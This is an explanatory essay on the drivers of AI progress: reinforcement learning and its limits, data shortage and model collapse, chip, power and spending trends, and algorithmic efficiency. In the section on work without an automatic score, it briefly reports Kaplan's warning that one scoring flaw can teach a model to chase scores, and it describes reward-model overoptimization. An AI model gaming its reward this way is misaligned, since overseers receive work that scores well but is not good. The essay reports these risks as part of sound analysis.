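Developers can keep the long answers that pass a check and train the next model to reach them more directly. Genewein and colleagues compare this process with AlphaZero and expect it to matter most where millions of people use a model, because their use produces a lot of material slightly beyond what the model could do unaided. They also report that the stages after general pretraining, often built on artificial reinforcement-learning tasks, have begun to use as much computing power as pretraining, or more.

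### How much reinforcement learning adds

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, compares each model's pretraining loss with its score on Anthropic's capability index, the AECI. The figures below come from two press accounts, Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) and 机器之心's more detailed *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

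| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Only losses from the same company are comparable, because OpenAI and Anthropic measure them on different data. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text about equally well, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5, a larger model without the same training in reasoning, predicts text better than any of them but scores below o1. It still scores ten points higher than GPT-4o, so pretraining clearly helped. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss sets a rough minimum for its ability but no maximum. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning.

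Epoch AI's public index shows much the same pattern. GPT-4o scores 128.8, only 2.6 points above the original GPT-4, which came out fourteen months earlier. OpenAI's o3, which came out eleven months after GPT-4o, scores 146.8, a gain of 18 points.

The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Unlike GPT-4o, o3 writes long reasoning before it answers, so part of the difference comes from extra computation at inference, although o3 had to learn to use that computation. The companies also changed other parts of training between these releases. Both indexes lean towards mathematics and programming, so a 22-point gain may come with a much smaller gain in tasks such as giving career advice.

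In late 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI and Anthropic had each roughly doubled their pace on the index just once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. A natural explanation is that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later. If so, the method produced a lasting increase in pace at both companies, since each trend stayed roughly straight after the increase. The dates don't fit perfectly, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. Anthropic may have scaled the method up only later, but its coding agents were also becoming useful to its own researchers around the same time, which could explain some of the increase.

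### New abilities or sharper old ones

A model that scores higher after reinforcement learning may not have gained new abilities. It may only have become more reliable at things it could already do sometimes. Yue and colleagues tested this by comparing models after reinforcement learning with their base models, which had only been pretrained. For code and image problems, they mostly had to start from models already trained to follow instructions.

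They measure pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. This is ordinary accuracy when k is 1, and a large k shows what share of the problems the model can solve at all. Suppose a base model gets one problem right 5% of the time and another 1% of the time. In 128 attempts, it has a 99.9% chance of solving the first at least once and a 72% chance of solving the second. If reinforcement learning raises the first rate to 80% and lowers the second to zero, average accuracy rises from 3% to 40%, but the model can now solve only one of the two problems.

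Yue and colleagues tested open models with 7 to 32 billion weights, mainly from the Qwen family, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. In almost every case, the models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt at each, but fewer when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. As training went on, the share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) kept rising, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

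Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. In programming, passing every test by chance is nearly impossible. In mathematics, the researchers checked the reasoning on problems that a base model rarely got right. On a set of school-level problems, 24 of 25 had at least one solution with sound reasoning. The base models also already gave a reasonable probability to the solutions that the trained models preferred. Six reinforcement-learning algorithms gave similar results.

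Distillation from a stronger model did extend the range of problems a model could solve, but this doesn't explain how the stronger model got its abilities.

If this finding holds generally, reinforcement learning draws on abilities the model already gained in pretraining, and progress far past human level would need either better pretraining or a different method. Several later papers dispute the finding. *ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia, trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks, with safeguards to keep its answers varied. On some of the tasks, especially logic puzzles, the trained model solved problems that the starting model failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tests, where the starting model was already strong, the team found the same narrowing that Yue and colleagues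 had.

*Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) traced part of the narrowing to GRPO, which mostly reinforces correct answers that were already likely. Giving extra reward for correct but unlikely answers made a theorem-proving model more likely to find a proof when allowed many attempts. A later reply, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), argues that training on a planned progression of problems can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues measured therefore seems to come partly from short training and particular methods.

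It is also hard to say when an ability is new. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would contain every correct proof given an astronomical number of attempts, so whether an ability counts as new depends on how many attempts are realistic. Take a problem that needs 20 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right half the time succeeds about once in a million attempts. If reinforcement learning on shorter problems raises each step to 95%, the model succeeds 36% of the time. The old model could already get each step right some of the time, but for practical purposes the full solution is new. Much of human expertise may also consist of performing familiar steps more reliably.

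Kaplan's figures are consistent with reinforcement learning either sharpening abilities the base model already has or adding new ones, because benchmark scores mostly reflect what a model does in one or a few attempts. OpenAI's mathematical results are harder to explain as sharpening alone, but the company hasn't released the base model, so outsiders can't check whether it would sometimes have produced the same proofs. AlphaZero began with random play, which shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always need existing ability to build on. However, it had an exact simulator, and few jobs outside games have one.

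### Running out of human text

Larger models need more text for pretraining, and developers are scaling up models much faster than people write new text. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Images, audio and video add to the supply, but Genewein and colleagues doubt that people can produce those fast enough either.

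A simple way to get more from limited human text is to reuse it. Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on an equal amount of new text, but that further repetition helps less and less. Models can also write their own training text. Yang's *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026) shows that a model with a fixed amount of human text can write more text from it and train on that text to become better at pretraining tasks, without help from a stronger model. In another experiment, Yang had a model rewrite a small collection of specialist texts in many forms, which helped a model learn facts it would barely have picked up from the originals. The generated text helps models learn more from the observations in the original text, but it adds no new observations about the world.

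Developers can also get new data from a system's own experience. In a simulator, more computing power produces more data. Genewein and colleagues point to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which learned from a huge number of automatically generated tasks. Its training program repeatedly selected the agent's better interactions and trained the agent on them.

A severe shortage of text should slow improvement in pretraining loss. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate from OpenAI's figures that loss has instead fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, also reads the figures as evidence against a plateau. However, OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, and code is the easiest kind of text to generate and check automatically, so the figures are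 weaker evidence about subjects such as history or medicine.

### Training on a model's own output

Training on generated text can degrade a model, a problem researchers call model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a model on human text, then trained each later model on the output of the one before it. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

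When each model trains on the previous model's output, rare information disappears first. If a fact appears in one document in a thousand and a model writes a thousand documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions it. The next model then can't learn the fact, and neither can any model after it. Small errors also accumulate, because each model trains on the previous one's mistakes.

Model collapse depends on replacing the human text with model output, which developers have no reason to do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues added each generation's output to the original data. In a simple statistical model, the error from repeated training then stays below about 1.64 (π²/6) times the first generation's error, however many generations follow. If each generation's output replaces the earlier data instead, the error grows in proportion to the number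 of generations.

Keeping the old data prevents decay, but the new data gets better only if something improves the model's output before it goes back into training. AlphaZero learned entirely from its own games and kept getting stronger, because search improved the moves and the rules determined who had won. A verifier similarly determines whether a proof is correct, so the quality of the check limits how far a model can teach itself. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues found is similar to collapse but milder, and it can happen even with a perfect check, because training can reward one correct method until the model stops using the others.

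### Work without an automatic score

The shortage of scores outside verifiable tasks is part of what Genewein and colleagues call the evaluation problem. They say developers need a large number of scores that cover all kinds of intelligence and still work when the system is better than its judges. Without such scores, they warn, improvement could stall or even reverse.

Human graders are slow, and they tend to reward answers that sound right to them. Developers often train another model to predict the graders' opinions, but heavy optimization for high predicted ratings exploits that model's errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one model to represent true human preferences, trained smaller models to imitate its scores, and then optimized a language model to score well with the smaller models. The smaller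 models' scores kept rising, but the first model's scores rose for a while and then fell.

Automatic scores have flaws too. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and according to 机器之心, Kaplan warns that during intensive training, a scoring mistake in just one of them can get a model into the habit of chasing scores.

Judging work is often easier than producing it, so a grader can sometimes train a system to perform somewhat better than the grader could. AI assistants may help by breaking a long report into separate claims and checking each one, which is the idea behind Paul Christiano's "iterated amplification". Developers can also wait for the results of a forecast or a sales plan and score the system on them, though chance affects those results.

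Skills learned on tasks that can be scored reliably might also carry over to tasks that can't. A model that learns to check its own algebra may get better at checking a legal argument. The record so far is mixed, judging by METR's results on designing tests of AI. Genewein and colleagues consider a general way of scoring superhuman work an unsolved problem. The lack of one is the most serious of these obstacles, because the remedies for the others mostly depend on someone or something being able to tell good output from bad.

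### Forming new concepts

A more philosophical objection is that models trained on human text can only rearrange human ideas. Genewein and colleagues call this the abstraction barrier and attribute it to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. He argues that computation works on symbols, and that only a being with experiences can first connect those symbols to the physical world. People developed concepts such as force through centuries of observation and testing, while a language model receives them ready-made. On this view, benchmark scores have risen rapidly because models are mastering what people already know, and the rise may slow sharply once they have done so.

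Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on as much text as models use today, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model would arrive at general relativity or quantum mechanics.

That is probably true, but it's a hard test, since no person living in 1650 could have passed it either. Physicists needed two more centuries of instruments and measurements, including a small unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. A model without those measurements would lack evidence as well as concepts.

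There is also some evidence that machines can form their own concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for patterns of play that don't appear in human games (*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023). They turned these into puzzles for four top grandmasters, and all four did better on new puzzles after studying AlphaZero's solutions. AlphaZero had learned these ideas from self-play, without human examples. Lerchner could reply that people had already divided the chess world into pieces and squares, and that machines cannot take that step themselves. The same reply applies to AI's mathematical proofs, since people posed the questions in terms they had already defined.

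The claim that forming concepts requires experience is much weaker. A program connected to cameras and a robot arm can group what it detects into categories, use them to predict what happens next, and drop the ones that predict badly. Whether it experiences anything makes no obvious difference to how useful the categories are. If the barrier is instead practical, caused by training mostly on text, learning from interaction could overcome it. Genewein and colleagues accept this possibility, and add that many copies of a system stuck near human level might still achieve far more together than one.

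Demis Hassabis has suggested a fairer test than the one about Newton, which is to train a model only on text up to 1911 and see whether it finds general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Success would be strong evidence against the barrier, but failure would be harder to interpret because far less text survives from before 1911 than modern models are trained on.

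## Growth in computing hardware, money and power

Almost every training method described so far works better with more computation. Larger pretraining runs, more attempts per problem in reinforcement learning and longer reasoning at inference all need chips. The computation developers can use depends on how much they spend and how much each dollar buys, and these have very different limits.

### Why more computation helps

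In pretraining, each weight takes part in about six arithmetic operations per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustment. Training a model with N weights on D tokens therefore takes about

C = 6 × N × D

operations. A trillion weights and 17 trillion tokens come to about 10^26. Many current models use only some of their weights for each token, and N then counts only those.

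Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted a scaling law to the results:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because some text is unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the model gets more weights, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. This is probably because language has a few very common patterns and a huge number of rare ones. A small model has room only for the common patterns, and a small body of text contains too few examples of the rare ones.

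The fitted values were α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With the best split of computation between weights and text, the loss above E is proportional to about C^(−0.15). Ten times the computation removes about 30% of this excess, and a hundred times removes half.

Developers also need chips for research. They try new methods on small models before using them on a large one, so a company with more chips can test more ideas.

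### How fast computation has grown

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures computing power in H100-equivalents. The H100 is the Nvidia chip AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. Its specified peak speed is about 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, but real workloads run slower.

All but two of the growth rates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The rate for the stock of chips comes from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, and the rate for capital spending comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

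| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest language-model training runs | 5× | Since 2020 |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | Recent trend |
| Total computing power of all AI chips | 3.3× | Since 2022 |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | Since 2024 |
| Capital spending by the largest cloud companies | 1.7× | 2025, with similar growth planned for 2026 |
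| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | Since 2023 |

Most of the growth in computing power has come from higher spending. Spending grew 1.7 times and computing power per dollar grew 1.49 times, and their product matches the 2.5-times growth in chip sales. For the largest training runs, costs rose 3.5 times a year, so better value for money has to explain only a factor of about 1.4.

Chip sales grew much faster in 2023, at about six times a year. Epoch AI finds signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips. The total stock of chips is still growing faster than sales because of the earlier surge. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, the stock's growth will slow towards the same rate.

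The largest developers have taken a growing share of the industry's computing power. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its chips also improved, so its computing power roughly quadrupled each year, reaching about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers together still used less than half of the world's AI computing power then.

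AI companies could keep expanding their computing power faster than the world total for a few more years by taking a larger share of it. Suppose two companies hold 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples. Their share grows by a third each year, so it doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% in five. After that, their computing power can grow only about as fast as the world total.

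### Limits on better chips

Performance per dollar improves in jumps as new generations of chips arrive. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to account for most new spending. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year on average over six decades, so the recent rate is normal, though the sources of the gain have changed.

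For most of that time, the gains came mainly from smaller transistors. Transistors are still shrinking, but slowly. Nvidia's Rubin has about 224 million transistors per square millimetre, according to Epoch AI's comparison of Nvidia and Huawei. Its successor, Feynman, should exceed 500 million in 2028, reportedly by stacking two layers of circuits, each only slightly denser than Rubin. The second layer needs its own silicon and makes heat harder to remove, so stacking doesn't cut the price of a transistor the way shrinking did.

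Manufacturers can also combine more silicon in one package. The machines that print circuits can't make a single piece larger than about 850 square millimetres, so Blackwell joins two pieces of about that size. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC plans to increase its packages from 5.5 times that limit in 2026 to 14 times in 2028. Adding silicon makes each chip more powerful but also more expensive.

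Another large gain came from using shorter numbers. A computer can store a weight in 16, 8 or 4 bits, and halving the length usually doubles the number of operations a chip can do each second. AI developers have moved much of their work from 16 bits to 8, and Blackwell chips support 4. But four bits can represent only 16 values, and rounding errors build up during training. Two more halvings would leave a single bit, so this source of gains is close to running out.

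Memory bandwidth often limits a chip more than arithmetic does. Nvidia's B300 can do 13.5 × 10^15 operations a second on 4-bit numbers, but its memory supplies only 8 × 10^12 bytes a second, so the chip can do about 1,700 operations for each byte it loads. Generating one token for one user takes only about four operations per byte of weights loaded. To keep the chip busy, the operator would have to serve about 400 users at once, and each user's text also takes up memory.

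Improvements in memory and in the links between chips can matter more than faster arithmetic. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

Links between chips matter most in training, where tens of thousands of chips work on one model and must keep exchanging results. A chip sits idle while it waits for data. Nvidia connects 72 chips closely enough for them to work almost as one, and Huawei connects 384 weaker ones. As communication takes up more of the time, each added chip helps less, so links have to improve along with the chips.

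Factory capacity also limits how many chips developers can buy. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor, not the supply of processors themselves. Manufacturers can expand capacity for both, but new factories take years to build.

Nvidia has kept growing mainly by making more powerful chips. Epoch AI expects it to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, only 31% more than in 2025. Together, those chips would have as much computing power as about 23 million H100s, more than all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 combined.

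### Electric power

Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Memphis, is the largest known AI data centre, with computing power equal to 1.5 million H100s. Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. That would mean the largest site's computing power had grown about 2.2-fold a year, well below the fivefold yearly growth in the computing power used for training runs. Developers can link several sites or train for longer, but training for much more than a few months makes little sense while chips and methods keep improving.

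A gigawatt could supply roughly a million American homes. Developers can build a one-gigawatt data center in about two years, so many of those opening in 2028 are already under construction. OpenAI expects to have more than ten gigawatts of total capacity in 2027.

This growth can't continue for long. If OpenAI's capacity kept tripling every year from 1.9 gigawatts, it would reach about 460 gigawatts at the end of 2030, close to the average electricity use of the United States. More efficient chips help, and Nvidia says Rubin does 5.4 times as much computation per megawatt as Blackwell. But developers have so far used such gains to do more computation, while also using more power.

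Connecting to the grid is slow. A typical American power plant completed in 2023 started operating about five years after requesting a grid connection, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2024). Data centres need their own connections, and utilities may have to build new lines first. Some developers avoid the wait by generating power on site, as xAI did in Memphis with gas turbines, though turbine makers also have long backlogs of orders.

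Electricity is a small part of the total cost of a data center. At $60 per megawatt-hour, a gigawatt costs about $530 million a year, while a 1.1-gigawatt Amazon site in Indiana that supplies Anthropic cost around $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. Developers can therefore afford two or three times the usual price for power that arrives sooner. Power is more likely to delay new sites than to make them unprofitable.

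### Spending and revenue

The companies that train the leading models now have large revenues. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in the year to August 2026. That is still less than the $50 billion its president, Greg Brockman, said the company would spend on computing in 2026.

Anthropic comes closer to covering its costs. In its securities filing, it reported an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter…*). Revenue grew 47% from the previous quarter, after growing 144% the quarter before. The company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023 (Josh You, *Anthropic’s compute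 spending is increasing by 4x per year*). It has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, or thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

Most of the buildings and chips belong to cloud companies. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put their capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion. Epoch AI expected total capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year during 2026, almost 1% of the world economy. OpenAI and Anthropic together bring in around $110 billion a year in revenue.

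The gap between AI investment and revenue is smaller than it looks, because cloud companies also use AI chips to choose advertisements and serve other customers, and the equipment lasts several years. If it lasts five years, $1 trillion of equipment loses $200 billion of value a year. Investors would need annual revenue of several hundred billion dollars to cover that loss along with power, staff and interest. AI companies could reach that revenue within two years at recent growth rates. If growth stopped, many of the investments would lose money.

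Demand for AI currently exceeds supply. Demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year and supply three- to fourfold, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), though the two are hard to compare directly. Chip rental prices rose about 30% in the early months of 2026. Strong demand makes a sudden collapse in investment less likely, but it can't sustain the historical growth rate of spending.

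Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade. The table starts from $1 trillion in 2026 and compares that rate with the cloud companies' recent growth of 1.7-fold a year. It assumes a world economy of $120 trillion that grows 5% a year before adjusting for inflation.

| Year | Spending at 2.5× a year | Share of world economy | Spending at 1.7× a year | Share of world economy |
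|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1.0 trillion | 0.8% | $1.0 trillion | 0.8% |
| 2027 | $2.5 trillion | 2% | $1.7 trillion | 1.3% |
| 2028 | $6.3 trillion | 5% | $2.9 trillion | 2.2% |
| 2029 | $15.6 trillion | 11% | $4.9 trillion | 3.5% |
| 2030 | $39 trillion | 27% | $8.4 trillion | 6% |
| 2031 | $98 trillion | 64% | $14 trillion | 9% |

The world invests about a quarter of its output in everything from housing to roads. If AI spending grew 2.5-fold each year, it would equal all of that investment by 2030. If it started from half as much, it would get there less than a year later. Even if it grew 1.7-fold each year, it would take more than a third of the world's investment by 2031. Spending can keep growing this fast only if AI makes the whole economy grow much faster within a few years.

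Computing power would keep growing even if spending grew more slowly. If spending only kept pace with the economy, better chips would still increase the computing power sold by a factor of about 1.6 each year. A tenfold increase would then take about five years, compared with less than a year and a half at the rate the largest training runs are growing.

The stock of chips would also keep growing for a while. When sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the latest year's sales make up 60% of all chips ever sold. If sales then stayed flat, the stock would grow by 60% in the next year and by 38% the year after.

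### How much the largest training runs matter

Frontier AI progress seems to depend less on enormous training runs than outsiders had assumed. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect, said that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations each, often far fewer. 机器之心 reports that these include models that advanced the frontier. The figure also covers reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong.

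By current standards, 10^26 operations is a modest amount of computing. Colossus 2 could in principle do that much 8-bit arithmetic in a little over a day at a third of its peak speed. The same number of operations would cost about $170 million on H100s rented for $2.50 an hour, using 16-bit numbers and 40% of peak speed. That is less than 2% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

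If single runs of this size are enough for frontier progress, neither chips nor power will limit them for years. Kaplan expects that better algorithms, the subject of the next section, could let a developer stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in any one run.

But McCandlish said "most" models, and Anthropic's largest may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who comments in the same thread, thinks that Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, used more. Outsiders know little about these quantities, however. Nesov had estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations, and he has now halved his estimate of the computing power behind it.

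The cost of a finished model also leaves out much of what the developer needed to make it. Researchers may run thousands of experiments to find a method that makes the final run cheap. A larger model may have written some of the training text or been the teacher in distillation, and McCandlish's figure may not include that work. Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

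Serving customers also takes a lot of computation, and it brings in money for more research. The growth of Anthropic's computing bill, about fourfold a year, therefore doesn't prove that research needs that much growth. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how companies divide their chips between research and customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish three measures, including how they allocate computation.

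### Chinese and American computing power

China offers a rough test of how far progress depends on hardware, because its companies have skilled researchers but far fewer chips. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, about 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The Chinese figure includes chips made in China.

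The gap in production is wider. Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia. Because its chips are far weaker, their combined computing power will equal that of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's total. American export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so Huawei's main manufacturer can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC can.

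Memory is the tighter limit for now. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even smuggling in ten times the Chinese supply in 2028 would raise Huawei's output to only about 11% of Nvidia's.

One of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* put the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, using 170 megawatts. That is almost twice as much power per unit of computation as OpenAI's data centres needed at the end of 2025. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, so inefficient chips are a smaller problem for it than making enough chips.

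Imports could change this quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that importing three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Smugglers also bring in chips, and trade data suggest that they moved about $3 billion worth through Malaysia (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

Despite this, Chinese models are not far behind American ones. On a version of Epoch AI's capability index for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai matches the level the best American models reached six or seven months earlier (Epoch AI's *Data Insights*). If computing power grows fivefold a year, it rises by a factor of about 2.6 in seven months, but the United States has received about seven times as much computing power as China. On this measure, the gap in ability is smaller than the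 gap in hardware would suggest.

This is weak evidence that hardware matters little, because Chinese developers can rent chips abroad, copy published methods and train on the outputs of American models. A follower may also need much less computation than the leader, which has to run the experiments that fail. Horinger could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about three weeks at a third of its peak speed, so even a country short of chips can train a model of that size. Such a country would find it harder to run thousands of experiments and serve hundreds of millions of users at the same time.

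### Forecasts of a slowdown

Forecasters have predicted before that the computation used to train AI would soon grow more slowly. In *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, found that the computation in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than elevenfold growth a year. In 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser at Georgetown University calculated that, at that rate, the largest run would cost more than US GDP by about 2026. They expected growth to slow, and it did, to about fivefold a year, but AI kept improving quickly.

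In 2024 Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that power, chips, data and communication delays would allow a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations by 2030. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26, the largest run in its published summary. If training runs grew fivefold each year from there, they would reach 2 × 10^29 in early 2029. It's too early to judge the 2024 forecast, and smaller runs wouldn't necessarily prove it wrong, because it was about what would be feasible rather than what developers would choose to do.

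Epoch AI has projected that tens to hundreds of models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2030. The McCandlish disclosure is a reason to be cautious about such forecasts, because if developers can reach the frontier with less computation, the count may be lower even though progress is just as fast. Total spending is easier to forecast over short periods. In February 2026 Epoch AI predicted $155.1 billion of capital spending for the first quarter, and the actual figure was $156.1 billion, though one quarter is little evidence about 2030.

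Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* projects that the growth in training computation will continue through 2030. In a more cautious analysis from May 2026, Epoch AI argues that within a few years the leading companies will run out of room to increase their share of total computing power. After that, fourfold annual growth in their computing power would require total spending to more than double every year. This requirement supports the more cautious view, unless AI greatly speeds up the economy first. Even then, Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to halt suddenly, because chips would keep improving and researchers could keep training new models with the computation they had.

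## More efficient algorithms

A developer whose supply of chips stopped growing could still make better models, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. By most estimates, algorithmic efficiency is the fastest-growing of the three factors in effective compute. It is also by far the hardest to measure from outside the company.

### Compute multipliers

A compute multiplier is the factor by which a new method cuts the computation needed for a given result. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave an example in a 2025 essay, quoted in the online post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. With a multiplier of two, a model that scores 40% on a coding test costs $5 million instead of $10 million, and one that scores 60% costs $50 million instead of $100 million. Amodei said that leading companies often find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes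 about 2, and occasionally about 10. Four multipliers of 1.2 together halve the computation, provided they don't overlap.

One example is the mixture-of-experts design. An ordinary network uses every weight to process every token. A mixture-of-experts network splits most of its weights into many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion on any one token. The model can therefore store a great deal without much computation per token. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimates the multiplier at about 2. For DeepSeek's more refined version, it may be 3.

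Another multiplier came from correcting a mistake. In 2020 OpenAI researchers concluded that developers should spend most of any extra computation on larger models rather than on more text. DeepMind's 2022 scaling law showed that the two should grow at roughly the same rate. DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens. According to the 2022 law, a model with 35 billion weights would reach the same loss if it trained on 700 billion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, Gopher needed 5.0 × 10^23 operations and the smaller model would need 1.5 × 10^23, so the multiplier is about 3.4. DeepMind tested the law by building a model called Chinchilla, and researchers still call the better split Chinchilla scaling. The mistake lasted two years, probably because it made little difference in small models and took many expensive training runs to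 find.

### How fast efficiency improves

Suppose a model from 2022 needed 10^24 operations to reach some loss, and a model from 2024 needed only 10^23 to reach the same loss. Efficiency rose tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year. Exact matches like this are rare, so researchers usually estimate the effect of publication year by fitting a scaling law to many models at once.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did this in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They added time to the DeepMind law:

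L = E + A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β.

Here N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens and t the number of years since a chosen starting date. With the fitted values of a and b, a model from year t performs like a model from the starting date with e^(at) times as many weights and e^(bt) times as many training tokens. Since computation is proportional to N × D, efficiency grows by a factor of e^(a+b) a year.

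Ho and colleagues analyzed more than 200 evaluations of models published between 2012 and 2023 and found that the computation needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months). An eight-month halving time corresponds to a + b = 1.04, or a 2.8-fold gain each year.

Later studies mostly use benchmark scores instead of loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also by Ho and colleagues, puts many benchmarks on one scale, as a capability index does, and estimates how much less computation models need each year to reach a given score. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares this estimate with those by Aaron Scher and by Parker Whitfill and colleagues, and adds its author's best guess.

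| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024), with updated data | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Scher (2025) | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Epoch AI's best guess, including later training stages | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The ranges are this wide because companies rarely publish how much computation they used, and few benchmarks stay useful for long. Estimates based on only a few models can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training computation. If that rate continued for a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

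The statistical models also rest on doubtful assumptions. Some assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which is false. Whitfill has argued that this assumption alone could make an estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

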